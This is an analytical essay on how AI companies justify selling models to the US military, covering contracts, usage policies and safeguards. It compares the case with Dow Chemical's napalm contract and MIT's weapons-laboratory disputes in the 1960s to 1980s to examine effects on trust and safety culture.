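# How AI Companies Justify Military Contracts, and What This Does to Trust and Internal Safety Culture

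## Background: the contracts, the arguments for them, and how words can affect trust

Several companies that develop large language models, the artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sell those models to armed forces. In the United States the customer is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The suppliers include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). These sales are contested, partly because of the companies' earlier promises. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to benefit all of humanity, and until 2024 its terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses. A company that has made such promises usually explains its decision to take a military contract to its staff and the public.

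AI companies ask people to believe promises that outsiders cannot easily check, for instance that they test new models for severe risks, or that they will listen to an employee who reports a danger. If a company's reasons for military work turn out to be misleading, people may trust these promises less too, but public debate tends to assume this effect without measuring it.

Disputes over military work are older than AI. Dow Chemical faced one over napalm in the 1960s, and university laboratories faced them over weapons research. A dispute over AI reached the courts in 2026, after Anthropic insisted on two limits to military use of Claude and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers national security.

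### What the companies sell

The simplest product is access to a chatbot much like the commercial one, which service members use inside a secure military environment. Fortune (2026) described versions of ChatGPT and Grok for handling sensitive but unclassified information. It noted that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

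Companies also build custom versions. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", which means engineers train an existing model further on the department's own material. It already supplied national security agencies with a family of models called Claude Gov. A custom model can contain different information from the public one and refuse different requests. Some companies also provide staff. xAI (2025) offered engineers with government security clearances, and a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract allows company engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field of operations.

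Most of these arrangements grew out of four agreements made in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced them together on 14 July, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each receiving one worth up to $200 million. The department committed just under $2 million when it made its award to OpenAI in June, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), and even the full $200 million would have equalled only 2 percent of the annual revenue that OpenAI claimed. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, still listed a potential value of just under $2 million after the department extended the agreement to June 2027. The money in this one deal therefore explains little about why OpenAI signed it, though the prospect of later deals may explain more. The Bulletin of the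 Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for the defence work of nine AI firms, a group that includes large investors in the model developers.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is the fullest public account of the agreements. It is based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. The companies, in turn, would comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world scenarios. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief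 officials on how adversaries use the technology.

This is closer to joint development than to a software sale. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom The Intercept interviewed, described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. The papers are limited as evidence, though, because officials blacked out many passages, the set includes only one contract for classified networks (OpenAI's), and a list of promised services doesn't show which ones the companies delivered. The Intercept also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

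### Policy, contract and safeguard

A company can try to limit military use of its models through a usage policy, a contract or technical safeguards, and public argument often confuses the three. A usage policy is a set of rules the company writes for its customers. A contract binds the company and the government to terms both accepted. A technical safeguard is part of the product. It can be training that makes a model decline certain requests, or a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and can block them.

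A usage policy binds a government only once it becomes part of a contract. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that this happens by default when an agency buys ordinary commercial software, because the vendor's standard terms then apply. The 2025 agreements are instead "other transactions", a type of agreement outside the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and the two sides negotiate their terms. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, recommended this flexible form to draw AI firms into defence work. It allows a supplier to write in its restrictions, but also allows the Pentagon to keep them out. A company can also rewrite its own policy whenever it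 chooses, so employees who rely on the published text depend on the company's willingness to keep it.

Ordinarily, only the parties can enforce a contract, so an employee who objects to a use, or a person whom the military watches with the help of a model, cannot sue under it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, added that the company's own remedies generally come too late, because the government acts on its reading of the terms and a dispute over that reading may take months or years to resolve. The company can cancel the contract, but by then the use has already happened. Cancelling may also fail to stop further use. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it in service until a replacement was available. When a model reaches the military through another supplier,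 as Claude did through the data company Palantir, the terms that count may be in a private agreement between two companies.

A technical safeguard operates at the moment of use, and whoever runs the system controls it. OpenAI describes its classified service as cloud-only, with filters that it runs and updates itself. By contrast, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the government was accusing it of interfering in military operations. Still, the two accounts show why the word "safeguard" means little unless one knows whose computers the model runs on. Even a company that runs its own filters may be contractually obliged to remove them on request, and Tillipman noted that OpenAI has not published the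 contract language that would show whether it is.

The Pentagon has tried to narrow all three. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). This language lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's usage policy. The memo also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman read as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

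### Six arguments for taking the work

Six reasons recur when AI companies defend military contracts, and companies often give several in one statement. Each reason depends on a factual claim. This matters for trust because people who disagree about the ethics of war can still agree that a company got its facts wrong.

The elected-government argument is that a democratic government, not its suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use technology. When Microsoft defended its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract in *Technology and the US military* (2018), it noted that in the United States "the military is controlled by civilian authorities". The argument depends on those authorities being able to see and correct what the military does with a product. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that Congress and the public often cannot see how far the military's use of AI systems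 adheres to the laws of war. A government's right to decide how it uses a tool also does not oblige anyone to sell it the tool. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but still refused its terms.

Google used the rival argument when it rewrote its AI principles in early 2025. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development", the company wrote in *Responsible AI*. This implies that refusing military work would give a hostile state an advantage. For that to be true of a single company, its refusal must leave the military noticeably worse equipped, which depends on how quickly others can fill the gap. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks after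 the break with Anthropic, so one refusal may do the military little harm in the long run. But commanders' reported dependence on Claude suggests that a refusal does real harm in the short run. The argument is much stronger against a joint refusal by every capable supplier than against a refusal by one.

The lawfulness argument is that existing law already forbids the uses people fear. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites "existing laws that heavily restrict DoW from domestic surveillance" among the company's grounds for confidence. Amodei had given a counterexample two days earlier. American agencies may buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A commentary from the University of Oxford likewise found significant gaps in the law on AI-enabled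 domestic surveillance. OpenAI soon added contract language on commercially acquired data, which it presented as making its principles clearer. The change also suggests that citing existing law had not been enough.

The safeguards argument relies on what a company's own contract terms, filters or staff will prevent, rather than on what the law forbids. "We retain full discretion over our safety stack", OpenAI wrote, meaning the filters and monitoring around its models. The argument fails if the company cannot observe how its models are used, or if the customer can have the filters loosened. It was partly tested when The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a contract document describing models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.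 OpenAI says that the department proposed the wording in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final contract omits it. If so, the document is good evidence that the department wanted such models but no evidence that OpenAI supplied them. The corresponding passage of the later classified contract is blacked out, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains similar wording.

The limited-use argument, that the work is non-offensive, general-purpose or too small to matter, is the easiest to compare with a contract. When OpenAI (2025) announced its award in June 2025, it wrote that the project would help the department "transform its administrative operations", and gave health care for service members and their families as an example. The Pentagon's notice of the same award, reproduced by HigherGov, gives the purpose as national security challenges in both "warfighting" and administrative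 work. OpenAI's description was therefore incomplete from the start about what the contract allows, which is what the limited-use argument depends on. An OpenAI official did tell Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibit using its models to develop or use weapons. The early prototypes may also have been administrative, and most military use of chatbots is probably routine.

The last argument, influence, is that a careful company does more good by taking part than by leaving the work to others. Microsoft said in 2018 that "to withdraw from this market is to reduce our opportunity to engage". This argument is the hardest of the six to test because it assumes that some decision went better than it would have without the company. The 2025 agreements create channels for influence, such as the risk forecasts and the comments on strategy, but the existence of these channels doesn't show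 that they have changed any decision. Good evidence would be a use that the military dropped, or a rule that it changed, because a supplier objected. If years of participation produced no such case, the assumption would look weak. Influence can also serve the supplier: Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

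Some of these arguments are difficult to reconcile. If the government alone should decide how to use a model, it is unclear why a company should keep filters that can block a lawful order. A company whose filters and advice do constrain the military is making some of those decisions itself. An employee who hears both the elected-government argument and the safeguards argument may reasonably ask which one the company believes.

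### Trust, safety culture, voice and exit

Trust involves several judgments that can change independently. The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In their model, this willingness depends on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant field. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable.

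The model fits classified work well because the people asked to trust a company can't monitor such work. It also helps distinguish kinds of damage to trust. A filter that fails despite honest effort casts doubt on a company's ability, while a false description of a contract casts doubt on its integrity, possibly even among employees who favour military work. Integrity in this sense also requires principles that the listener finds acceptable, so a pacifist may withdraw trust from a company that has described its weapons work with complete accuracy.

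The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. INSAG-4, a report published in 1991 by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, five years after the Chernobyl accident, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety problems the attention they deserve and put them ahead of competing goals. In an AI company, this means that researchers habitually raise the dangers they see and managers habitually act on them. A firm may keep or lose these habits whether or not staff leave over a military contract.

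The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for how dissatisfied people respond to a declining organisation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members can protest from inside, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. The threat of leaving can give a protest weight, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation then loses its strongest critics. Loyalty keeps some of them from leaving and gives voice time to work. Companies can also offer an option between the two, as Microsoft did when it defended its military work in 2018 and told employees who objected that it would support a move to another project or team. Such a move lets employees avoid work they object to, but it also takes them away from the work they could criticise with the most knowledge.

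### Four routes from a justification to an effect

A company's stated reasons could change trust or safety culture in at least four ways. Each requires different evidence, and they can operate at the same time.

Employees may judge their leaders' honesty by comparing the explanation they were given for a contract with what they later learn, and a mismatch may lower their belief in the leaders' integrity. A researcher could test this by measuring trust before and after a disclosure and checking whether it fell more among employees who learned of the mismatch than among those who did not. A fall among employees who approve of military work would be especially strong evidence, because dislike of the contract could not explain it. Psychologists have run experiments on perceived hypocrisy, which is closely related.

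A company's justification may also change who works there. Recruits and employees infer from it what sort of company they are dealing with, and join or leave depending on their own values. The average values of the staff can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind. Testing for this requires data on who applied, who accepted an offer and who left, compared with values recorded beforehand. A staff survey can easily mislead, because average confidence in the leadership rises when the least confident people resign.

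Third, people may learn whether objecting is safe. They see what happens to colleagues who question the official reasons, and judge from that whether to raise other problems, including technical dangers unrelated to the military. This is the most direct link to safety culture. A researcher could track how often staff report unrelated safety concerns, how willing they are to sign their names, and what managers do with the reports. A drop in reports could mean fear or fewer problems, so the researcher would also need to examine how objectors were treated and what happened to their careers.

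Finally, outsiders may come to doubt a company's other promises. Goodfriend concluded in the interview with The Intercept that the 2025 contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have placed on military use, but one researcher's inference does not establish a general pattern. To test for one properly, researchers would tell some people about the contract and its justification, tell others nothing, and ask both groups about a promise in a different field, such as testing new models for severe risks. If the groups differed only in their opinions of the military work, the contract did not damage trust in the other promise.

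Resignations and petitions are the most visible reactions. Neither alone can prove any of the four routes, although reporters tend to treat them as proof that trust has collapsed. People leave AI companies for money, exhaustion or a better project, and a public resignation letter gives only the reasons its writer chose to share with an audience. In spring 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, as the Miami Herald reported. Their petition is clear evidence that they opposed the work, but it doesn't show whether they thought their leaders dishonest or what the great majority who did not sign believed. On Hirschman's account, a petition can even be a sign of remaining trust, because people seldom appeal to someone they expect to ignore them.

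Timing also makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to a contract or to what was said about it, because the contract, the explanation and the press coverage usually arrive within days of each other. The best comparisons hold the contract fixed and vary what people heard about it, or follow the same employees as a company's explanation changes. Without such a comparison, a wave of departures after an announcement could equally be a response to a dishonest justification or to an honest one that many employees rejected.

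## Dow Chemical and napalm, 1965 to 1969

Dow Chemical, a Michigan company that made plastics, medicines and household goods, supplied napalm to American forces in Vietnam under a contract it won in 1965 and lost in 1969. Napalm is a burning jelly that sticks to whatever it touches, including skin. Dow sold the same product to the same customer throughout, but its executives changed their explanation. The case is therefore a test of how much an explanation matters, but only a rough one, because the war and the opposition to it grew over the same years.

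### A small contract and a convenient target

Harvard scientists developed napalm in 1942, and American forces used it in the Second World War and Korea with little objection at home. Napalm B, a newer mixture, was half polystyrene, a plastic that Dow and 16 other American firms made. The historian Robert Neer, writing for HistoryNet, traced the first orders to July 1965. The largest, for $11 million, went to United Technology Center in California, while Dow and Witco Chemical received contracts of up to $5 million each. Dow built a mixing line with ten workers at its plant in Torrance, near Los Angeles.

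Dow's president, H. D. Doan, said the napalm contract was worth about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one percent of sales, and expected a smaller share in 1967. All of Dow's government business made up less than five percent of sales. Time magazine gave a similar figure for napalm in autumn 1967 and noted that Lockheed had sold the Defense Department $1.5 billion in equipment the year before. So protesters did not pick Dow for its importance as a military supplier.

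Napalm protesters targeted United Technology Center before Dow. A Stanford group handed out leaflets at one of the company's plants in the winter of 1965, but the site was remote and few people noticed. When the group met the company's executives in January 1966, the executives said that the firm would have to work on napalm "just to stay in business" and that the weapon would help shorten the war. Dow became the national target even though it never defended its work so bluntly.

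Dow was easier for protesters to reach. By late 1967 it was the only company still producing napalm. It also sold Saran Wrap, a kitchen film, so shoppers could boycott the company, and pickets outside its New York office urged them to do so in May 1966, according to The Pop History Dig. Above all, it sent recruiters to the campuses where the antiwar movement was strongest. In an oral history, Brandt and Bohning's *E.N. (Ned) Brandt* (1992), the company's former public relations director recalled, "We were here and not over in Asia." Doan used to add that Dow's name looked neat on a picket sign.

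### From good citizenship to moral judgment

Dow's early position was a version of the elected-government argument. In a formal statement, which The New York Review of Books quoted in a critical July 1970 essay, the company called itself "a supplier of goods to the Defense Department and not a policymaker". It said "simple good citizenship" required it to supply what the government and the military felt they needed, whenever it had the technology and the government had chosen it as a supplier.

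Washington, not Dow, did set strategy in Vietnam, but Dow's claim that it therefore had a duty to supply napalm rested only on its appeal to "citizenship." The Air Force had asked Dow to bid but had not compelled it to produce anything.

By late 1967 Doan had changed his defense of the contract. In a statement for the company's magazine that also ran in The Wall Street Journal, he still held that Dow should make what "our fighting men need in time of war", but he now said that the company had "made a moral judgment on the long-range goals of our government" and supported them. He said Dow would withdraw its support if despotic leaders ever took over. He also answered yes to critics who had asked whether Dow would stand judgment if history proved it wrong.

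This was more candid than the earlier statement but harder to defend, because a company that says it has judged its customer's goals can no longer say that judging them is not its role. Doan seems to have known that the simpler answer no longer worked, since he wrote that it would have satisfied almost anyone 25 years earlier.

He also relied on claims about the war that Dow could not check. Soldiers said that napalm had saved American lives, and they may well have been right about its value in close combat. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, whose department was Dow's customer, wrote a letter denying that American forces used napalm indiscriminately, which was the point that troubled Dow's critics most. But newspapers had already printed evidence that cast doubt on his assurance. Neer cites a September 1965 New York Times dispatch about air strikes that hit civilians, in which a pilot answered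 "Who the hell knows?" when asked whether any had died.

The harshest criticism compared Dow with the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they had only followed orders. Doan rejected the comparison because the American government, unlike Hitler's, still represented the people. That is a good defense of the government, but it does not address the critics' claim about suppliers. An essay in The New York Review of Books, by a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Dow, explained that claim in full. Under the Nuremberg Principles, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders remains responsible if a moral choice was possible. The essay argued that a company has less excuse than the soldier, because it is under no military discipline and a purchase order is only a chance to profit. It added that the makers of Zyklon, the gas used in the extermination camps, could at least have pointed to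 its possible use as a pesticide, while napalm, as far as the author knew, had no civilian use.

The parallel with the camps is weakest when it comes to purpose, because the camps existed to murder civilians, whereas napalm had real military targets, even where pilots used it recklessly. The author also conceded that the Nuremberg rulings covered only aggressive war and that the argument still needed a precedent in court. But the argument does not depend on the parallel with the camps. If a soldier must refuse some orders from an elected government, then a supplier is not excused merely because the government it supplies was elected.

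Not every critic went so far. In November 1967, a Dow recruiter's visit to the University of Michigan prompted a teach-in. One speaker there said that companies should respond to pressure from their customers and employees, but urged opponents of the war to work mainly through political parties (*Dow Chemical Recruiter Triggers U-M Teach-In*, Ann Arbor News, 1967).

Dow gave its shareholders another argument. In March 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, which had been given a few Dow shares, proposed that the company sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on people. Dow kept the proposal off the ballot. Its lawyer argued that choosing products and customers was ordinary business for managers to decide, and that the proposal was political. Judge Tamm, in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970),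 found this hard to reconcile with management's statements elsewhere, some of them in Dow's own publications, that it made napalm despite business considerations because it thought this was morally and politically right. Dow later allowed a vote, and less than 3 percent supported the proposal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* (1972). By then the company had stopped making napalm, so the result could change little.

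### The campus protests and Wisconsin

Brandt counted 226 major campus disturbances over three school years. The Pop History Dig gives 133 demonstrations against Dow recruiters in 1967. The protests varied greatly in size. According to Indiana University Libraries' *1967 Dow Chemical Sit-in part 1*, about 35 students forced their way into a lobby at Indiana University on 30 October 1967 and sat down outside the interview rooms. At Harvard, about 250 students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours.

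The worst violence that autumn was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The university's *Timeline* describes a peaceful first day, 17 October, with about 125 picketers outside the Commerce Building. Dow's recruiters returned at 8:30 the next morning. By 11 about 200 people filled a corridor, and many sat blocking the doors. When a student arrived for an interview, demonstrators refused to let him in, and one held him with an arm around his neck. The campus police chief tried to arrest three protesters, gave up as the crowd turned hostile, and called in the city police.

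At 1 p.m. the chief declared the assembly unlawful, but nobody left. Negotiations failed, and half an hour later the police, heavily outnumbered, went in and began striking protesters with riot sticks and dragging them out. Witnesses disagreed about whether the crowd had surged at the officers first and whether the officers used too much force. Outside, people threw rocks, pipes and bricks, and the police used tear gas on the campus for the first time.

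Hospitals treated nearly 50 students and 19 officers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Protest Facts*, and the university suspended 13 protesters. The next day 4,000 of the 17,000 students in the College of Letters and Science missed class, about 3,000 more than usual. The students who voted for the boycott wanted the university to ban city police from the campus and to spare the leaders of the sit-in, so the absences are better evidence of what students thought of the police than of what they thought of Dow or napalm. In a survey late that year, 27 percent of Wisconsin students said they had ever taken an active part in any demonstration.

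### Did recruiting suffer?

Dow said that the protests had not hurt its recruiting. Doan wrote in 1967 that the company was holding more interviews than the year before and had detected no decline in the quality of the students it met. It planned to visit 330 colleges and hold more than 11,000 interviews that school year. In spring 1968 Time reported 9,595 interviews between 1 September and 1 March, 900 (about 10 percent) more than a year earlier. College placement officers suggested that the publicity had helped. Many students apparently came to defy the demonstrators or to support Dow's right to recruit.

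These figures come from Dow and cover interviews, not hires. They could have risen because the company visited more colleges or because more students wanted any job in industry. The one report on hiring is from Time, which wrote in autumn 1967 that Dow was signing up graduates at about the same pace as the year before. That was early in a season when interviews were up. Still, the figures show that students did not generally refuse to talk to Dow.

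The total can also stay steady while the mix of applicants changes. Dow's chief recruiter, Ramon Rolf, worried about losing "the real bright, sensitive individual" who sees a mob and stays away. Students who disliked the protesters could have replaced students who disliked napalm without changing the number Dow hired. Doan admitted that the company might have lost outstanding scientists in this way, but he could not count them.

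Evidence from outside the company is mixed. Koch, a chemical engineering student at Wisconsin, interviewed with Dow during the disruption, took a research job and worked there for about 34 years. In February 1968 The Harvard Crimson reported that Dow had interviewed about 100 business students without trouble, though one recruiter said that "the scientific end" was quite different. But Judge Tamm noted that Dow's management was repeatedly quoted as accepting that napalm "actively impaired the company's public relations and recruitment activities". This is the strongest evidence against the no-harm claim because it was an admission against the company's interest. However, it is not a measurement, and it may refer to blocked interviews rather than lost recruits.

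Protesters sometimes seriously disrupted Dow's recruiting schedule, although Brandt later claimed they never did. Wisconsin's chancellor suspended further interviews after the riot, according to Winter's *Wisconsin Confrontation*, an October 1967 article in the Michigan Daily. Dow called off a visit to New York University that November, and Brandeis University barred its recruiters in December. The university's record shows no deaths on the day of the Wisconsin protest, although Brandt remembered some. A bomb at an army mathematics centre on the Wisconsin campus did kill a researcher in 1970.

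To settle the question, a historian would need to compare Dow's job offers and acceptances, by academic subject and year, with those of a chemical company that recruited on the same campuses but made no napalm. Without that comparison, the fairest reading is that Dow kept its supply of candidates but may have lost some of the best ones.

There is even less evidence about Dow's existing staff. Activists in London obtained a list of employees and pressed them to resign publicly, and Brandt said that none did. The lack of resignations is very little evidence of what employees thought or felt able to say. There was at least some disagreement on the board. Doan wrote that the directors had concluded "there could be no other choice", but the International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'* quotes a PBS account that mentions dissenters when the board debated the matter in 1967.

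Dow became much better known during the protests. A company survey taken just before they began found that 38 percent of Americans had heard of Dow, and Brandt recalled that the figure was 93 or 94 percent three years later. These figures don't measure approval. Doan complained that people were coming to see Dow as "the company that produces napalm", though he could detect no effect on sales.

### How the contract ended

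In May 1968 antiwar groups arranged a lecture for Dow's directors on what napalm does, but the board still voted to renew the contract, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. In June 1969 Dow lost the next round of bidding to American Electric, a Los Angeles firm that had previously made the napalm containers.

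The New York Review of Books essay suggested that Dow had "permitted itself to be outbid", and asked why good citizenship no longer required it to keep the contract. The suspicion is reasonable, because napalm brought in little money and took up a great deal of management time (Brandt remembered working 20 hours a day), so Dow had good reason to bid high and lose quietly. But a firm with little to gain might also have bid carelessly, and Dow officials said at the time that they would bid again, though the company never made napalm for the military again. Only the bid, or a record of the directors' discussion of it, could show whether Dow lost on purpose.

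American forces were still dropping napalm on a huge scale in April 1972, nearly three years after Dow's exit. Doan had called it "unthinkable" that Dow would not supply the materials soldiers needed, but the military evidently did not need Dow in particular, at least once another firm had time to take over. Even if the protesters drove a famous company out of the trade, they did not reduce the supply.

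Dow's official history, published in 1968, concluded that the protest campaign had no apparent short-term effect on sales or recruiting. Brandt had helped choose its author, who dedicated the book to him and his wife. In 1992 Brandt still thought that emotion had obscured the facts, and he was proud that the recruiters had kept working. The longer-term effects of the napalm protests are hard to separate from those of Agent Orange, a herbicide that Dow also supplied for the war, and of the later disputes over dioxin. In the mid-1980s Dow responded to all three with an advertising campaign that cost more than $50 million and showed cheerful graduates looking forward to jobs at the company. Brandt attributed Dow's reluctant withdrawal from South Africa in about 1986 partly to napalm. By his account, the 1960s had made Dow a favourite target, and its managers expected the anti-apartheid movement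 to single it out next.

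## University laboratories: MIT in 1969 and the missile-defence boycott of 1985

Students who objected to Dow's recruiters could try to keep them off campus, but at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the university itself did the weapons work. Its Instrumentation Laboratory worked on guidance for the Apollo spacecraft and for Poseidon, the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missile. Protesters targeted the laboratory in 1969. In 1985 scientists at MIT and many other universities fought over missile-defence funding. Many of the objectors in both disputes understood the technology. Some thought the official reasons for the work were immoral, while others thought they were false. This difference affected what the objectors did and how officials could answer them.

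### The stoppage of 4 March 1969

Late in 1968, MIT students called for a research strike. According to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, the physicist Kurt Gottfried reworked their statement into something senior professors might accept and took it to Herman Feshbach and Francis Low of the physics faculty. Fifty senior professors signed the result, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics. In the text, which survives as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), they warned about the misuse of scientific knowledge and declared that the government's actions in Vietnam had "shaken our confidence in its ability to make wise and humane decisions". This was an attack on the elected-government argument, because the signers no longer trusted the government's judgment enough to let it decide how their work was used.

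Inside Higher Ed reported that some professors disliked the word "strike" because it threatened confrontation, so the plan became a one-day research stoppage. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society. According to a book review republished by the history site Bunk, this blunted the protest. The students' group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, wanted scientists to "assert responsibility for the fruits of their research" and to organise against the military-industrial complex. Professors outside both groups issued a *Public Statement* that endorsed the discussion "without exception" but treated the request to stop work as a separate matter.

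The participants gave up little by missing a day's research with the university's approval, so the stoppage is weak evidence that they distrusted MIT's leaders. It was what Hirschman called voice, which means trying to change an institution rather than leaving it, and the leaders responded to it.

### Service to the nation, and a promise of civilian work

MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review the Instrumentation Laboratory and the larger Lincoln Laboratory, which also got most of its money from the Pentagon. William Pounds of MIT's Sloan School of Management led the panel, a task an interviewer in MIT's *William F. Pounds* (2009) called "unenviable". In instructions preserved by the American Institute of Physics, Johnson asked the panel to weigh what the laboratories meant for education and research, and for MIT's "responsibility for service to the nation". His instructions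 therefore already included an argument for the laboratories. Like Dow's appeal to good citizenship, a duty to serve the nation does not by itself determine which projects a university must accept.

The panel tried to settle that by asking how close each project was to becoming a weapon. Time's *Universities* reported that every member thought Poseidon improper for a university-connected laboratory, now that it was past basic research. They split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority defended the project because such aircraft could speed travel between cities and were still far from a production prototype. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a panel member, replied that their main use would be "repressing domestic insurgency" abroad. The majority was making a version of the limited-use argument, and its truth depended on who would eventually buy the aircraft, which technical knowledge did little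 to help predict. Time expected the panel's proposed screening committee to have great trouble with such cases.

By October 1969 MIT's governing board had decided to refuse weapons contracts and emphasise civilian research on urban problems. The laboratory's founder and director, Charles Stark Draper, retired after the decision. "But why tear down what we've already built up?" he asked, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). He did not object to a new laboratory for urban problems, but he doubted that civilian projects would attract enough money and expected some researchers to leave for better-paid work.

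Draper disputed the factual claim in MIT's plan that the laboratory could support itself on civilian work, while the students mostly disputed the morality of its existing work. He had an interest in keeping the contracts, but he also knew very well who funded guidance research.

The new policy did not satisfy the protesters either. In November a coalition of about 25 Boston groups picketed the laboratory as part of five days of action against war research. Sternhell (1969), in *Police Rout NAC Pickets in Protest*, described 375 demonstrators circling outside the entrances with linked arms from shortly after 7 a.m. At 9 a.m., 200 to 300 police officers moved in with clubs, rifles, tear gas and dogs, and cleared the street within half an hour. Fifteen demonstrators reported injuries, none serious, and police made one arrest.

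### What separation changed

About a year after the March stoppage, MIT announced that it would give up the laboratory, by then named after Draper. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit corporation on 1 July 1973 (Draper Laboratory, 1998).

By separating from the laboratory, MIT chose exit and gave up its voice in what the laboratory did next. MIT's president no longer had to defend the laboratory's contracts, but an MIT committee could no longer screen them. Students and professors who objected to a project could no longer complain about it as members of the same institution.

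There is much less evidence that the work itself changed. The anniversary history celebrates the laboratory's part in Apollo and in the Fleet Ballistic Missile programme, the Navy series that included Poseidon. A laboratory that had given up weapons work would probably not describe itself that way. Lists of its contracts before and after 1973, sorted by purpose, would show more precisely how much the mix of work changed. The historian Bridger (2011) concluded in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that the campus upheavals of the period changed some university contracting policies "with ambiguous results".

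MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, and continued military research there, away from the campus, after parting with the laboratory that had drawn the most protest. According to MIT News, a committee that MIT's president formed in 1986 found that missile-defence funding paid for "a major fraction" of Lincoln's programme but only a minor fraction of research on campus.

Other universities had found similar ways to distance themselves from military research. *The Cold War and American Science*, a history of such research at MIT and Stanford, quotes the Stanford administrator Frederick Terman on Harvard, which publicly banned classified research. Terman said Harvard generally overlooked violations, for example by letting professors do secret work as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency", he remarked. Terman was defending Stanford's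 own classified contracts and had reason to make a rival look inconsistent, but the arrangement he described would have let a university maintain a public ban on classified research while keeping access to the work.

### Missile defence and the value of a university's name

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics and newspapers called Star Wars, was meant to develop sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that could destroy missiles in flight. By 1985 the administration was proposing to spend $26 billion on research over five years.

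James Ionson ran the SDI office that paid for university research. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, he told university researchers in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to the programme and would "influence the Congress to be more generous" in funding it. In early June, MIT's president, Paul Gray, called this a "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement" and an attempt to cut short public debate. He said the university "will not be so used".

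Ionson later denied that his office was meant to build support on campuses. "That's garbage, absolute garbage", he told Charles in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, adding that he respected academics more than his opponents did. He may well have wanted the research for its own sake and also welcomed the political help. Gray's worry about the use of MIT's name was well founded. Ionson had claimed that Caltech, MIT and Stanford were members of SDI research consortiums, and Physics Today reported that their presidents objected, saying the members were individual researchers or semi-autonomous centres such as Lincoln Laboratory.

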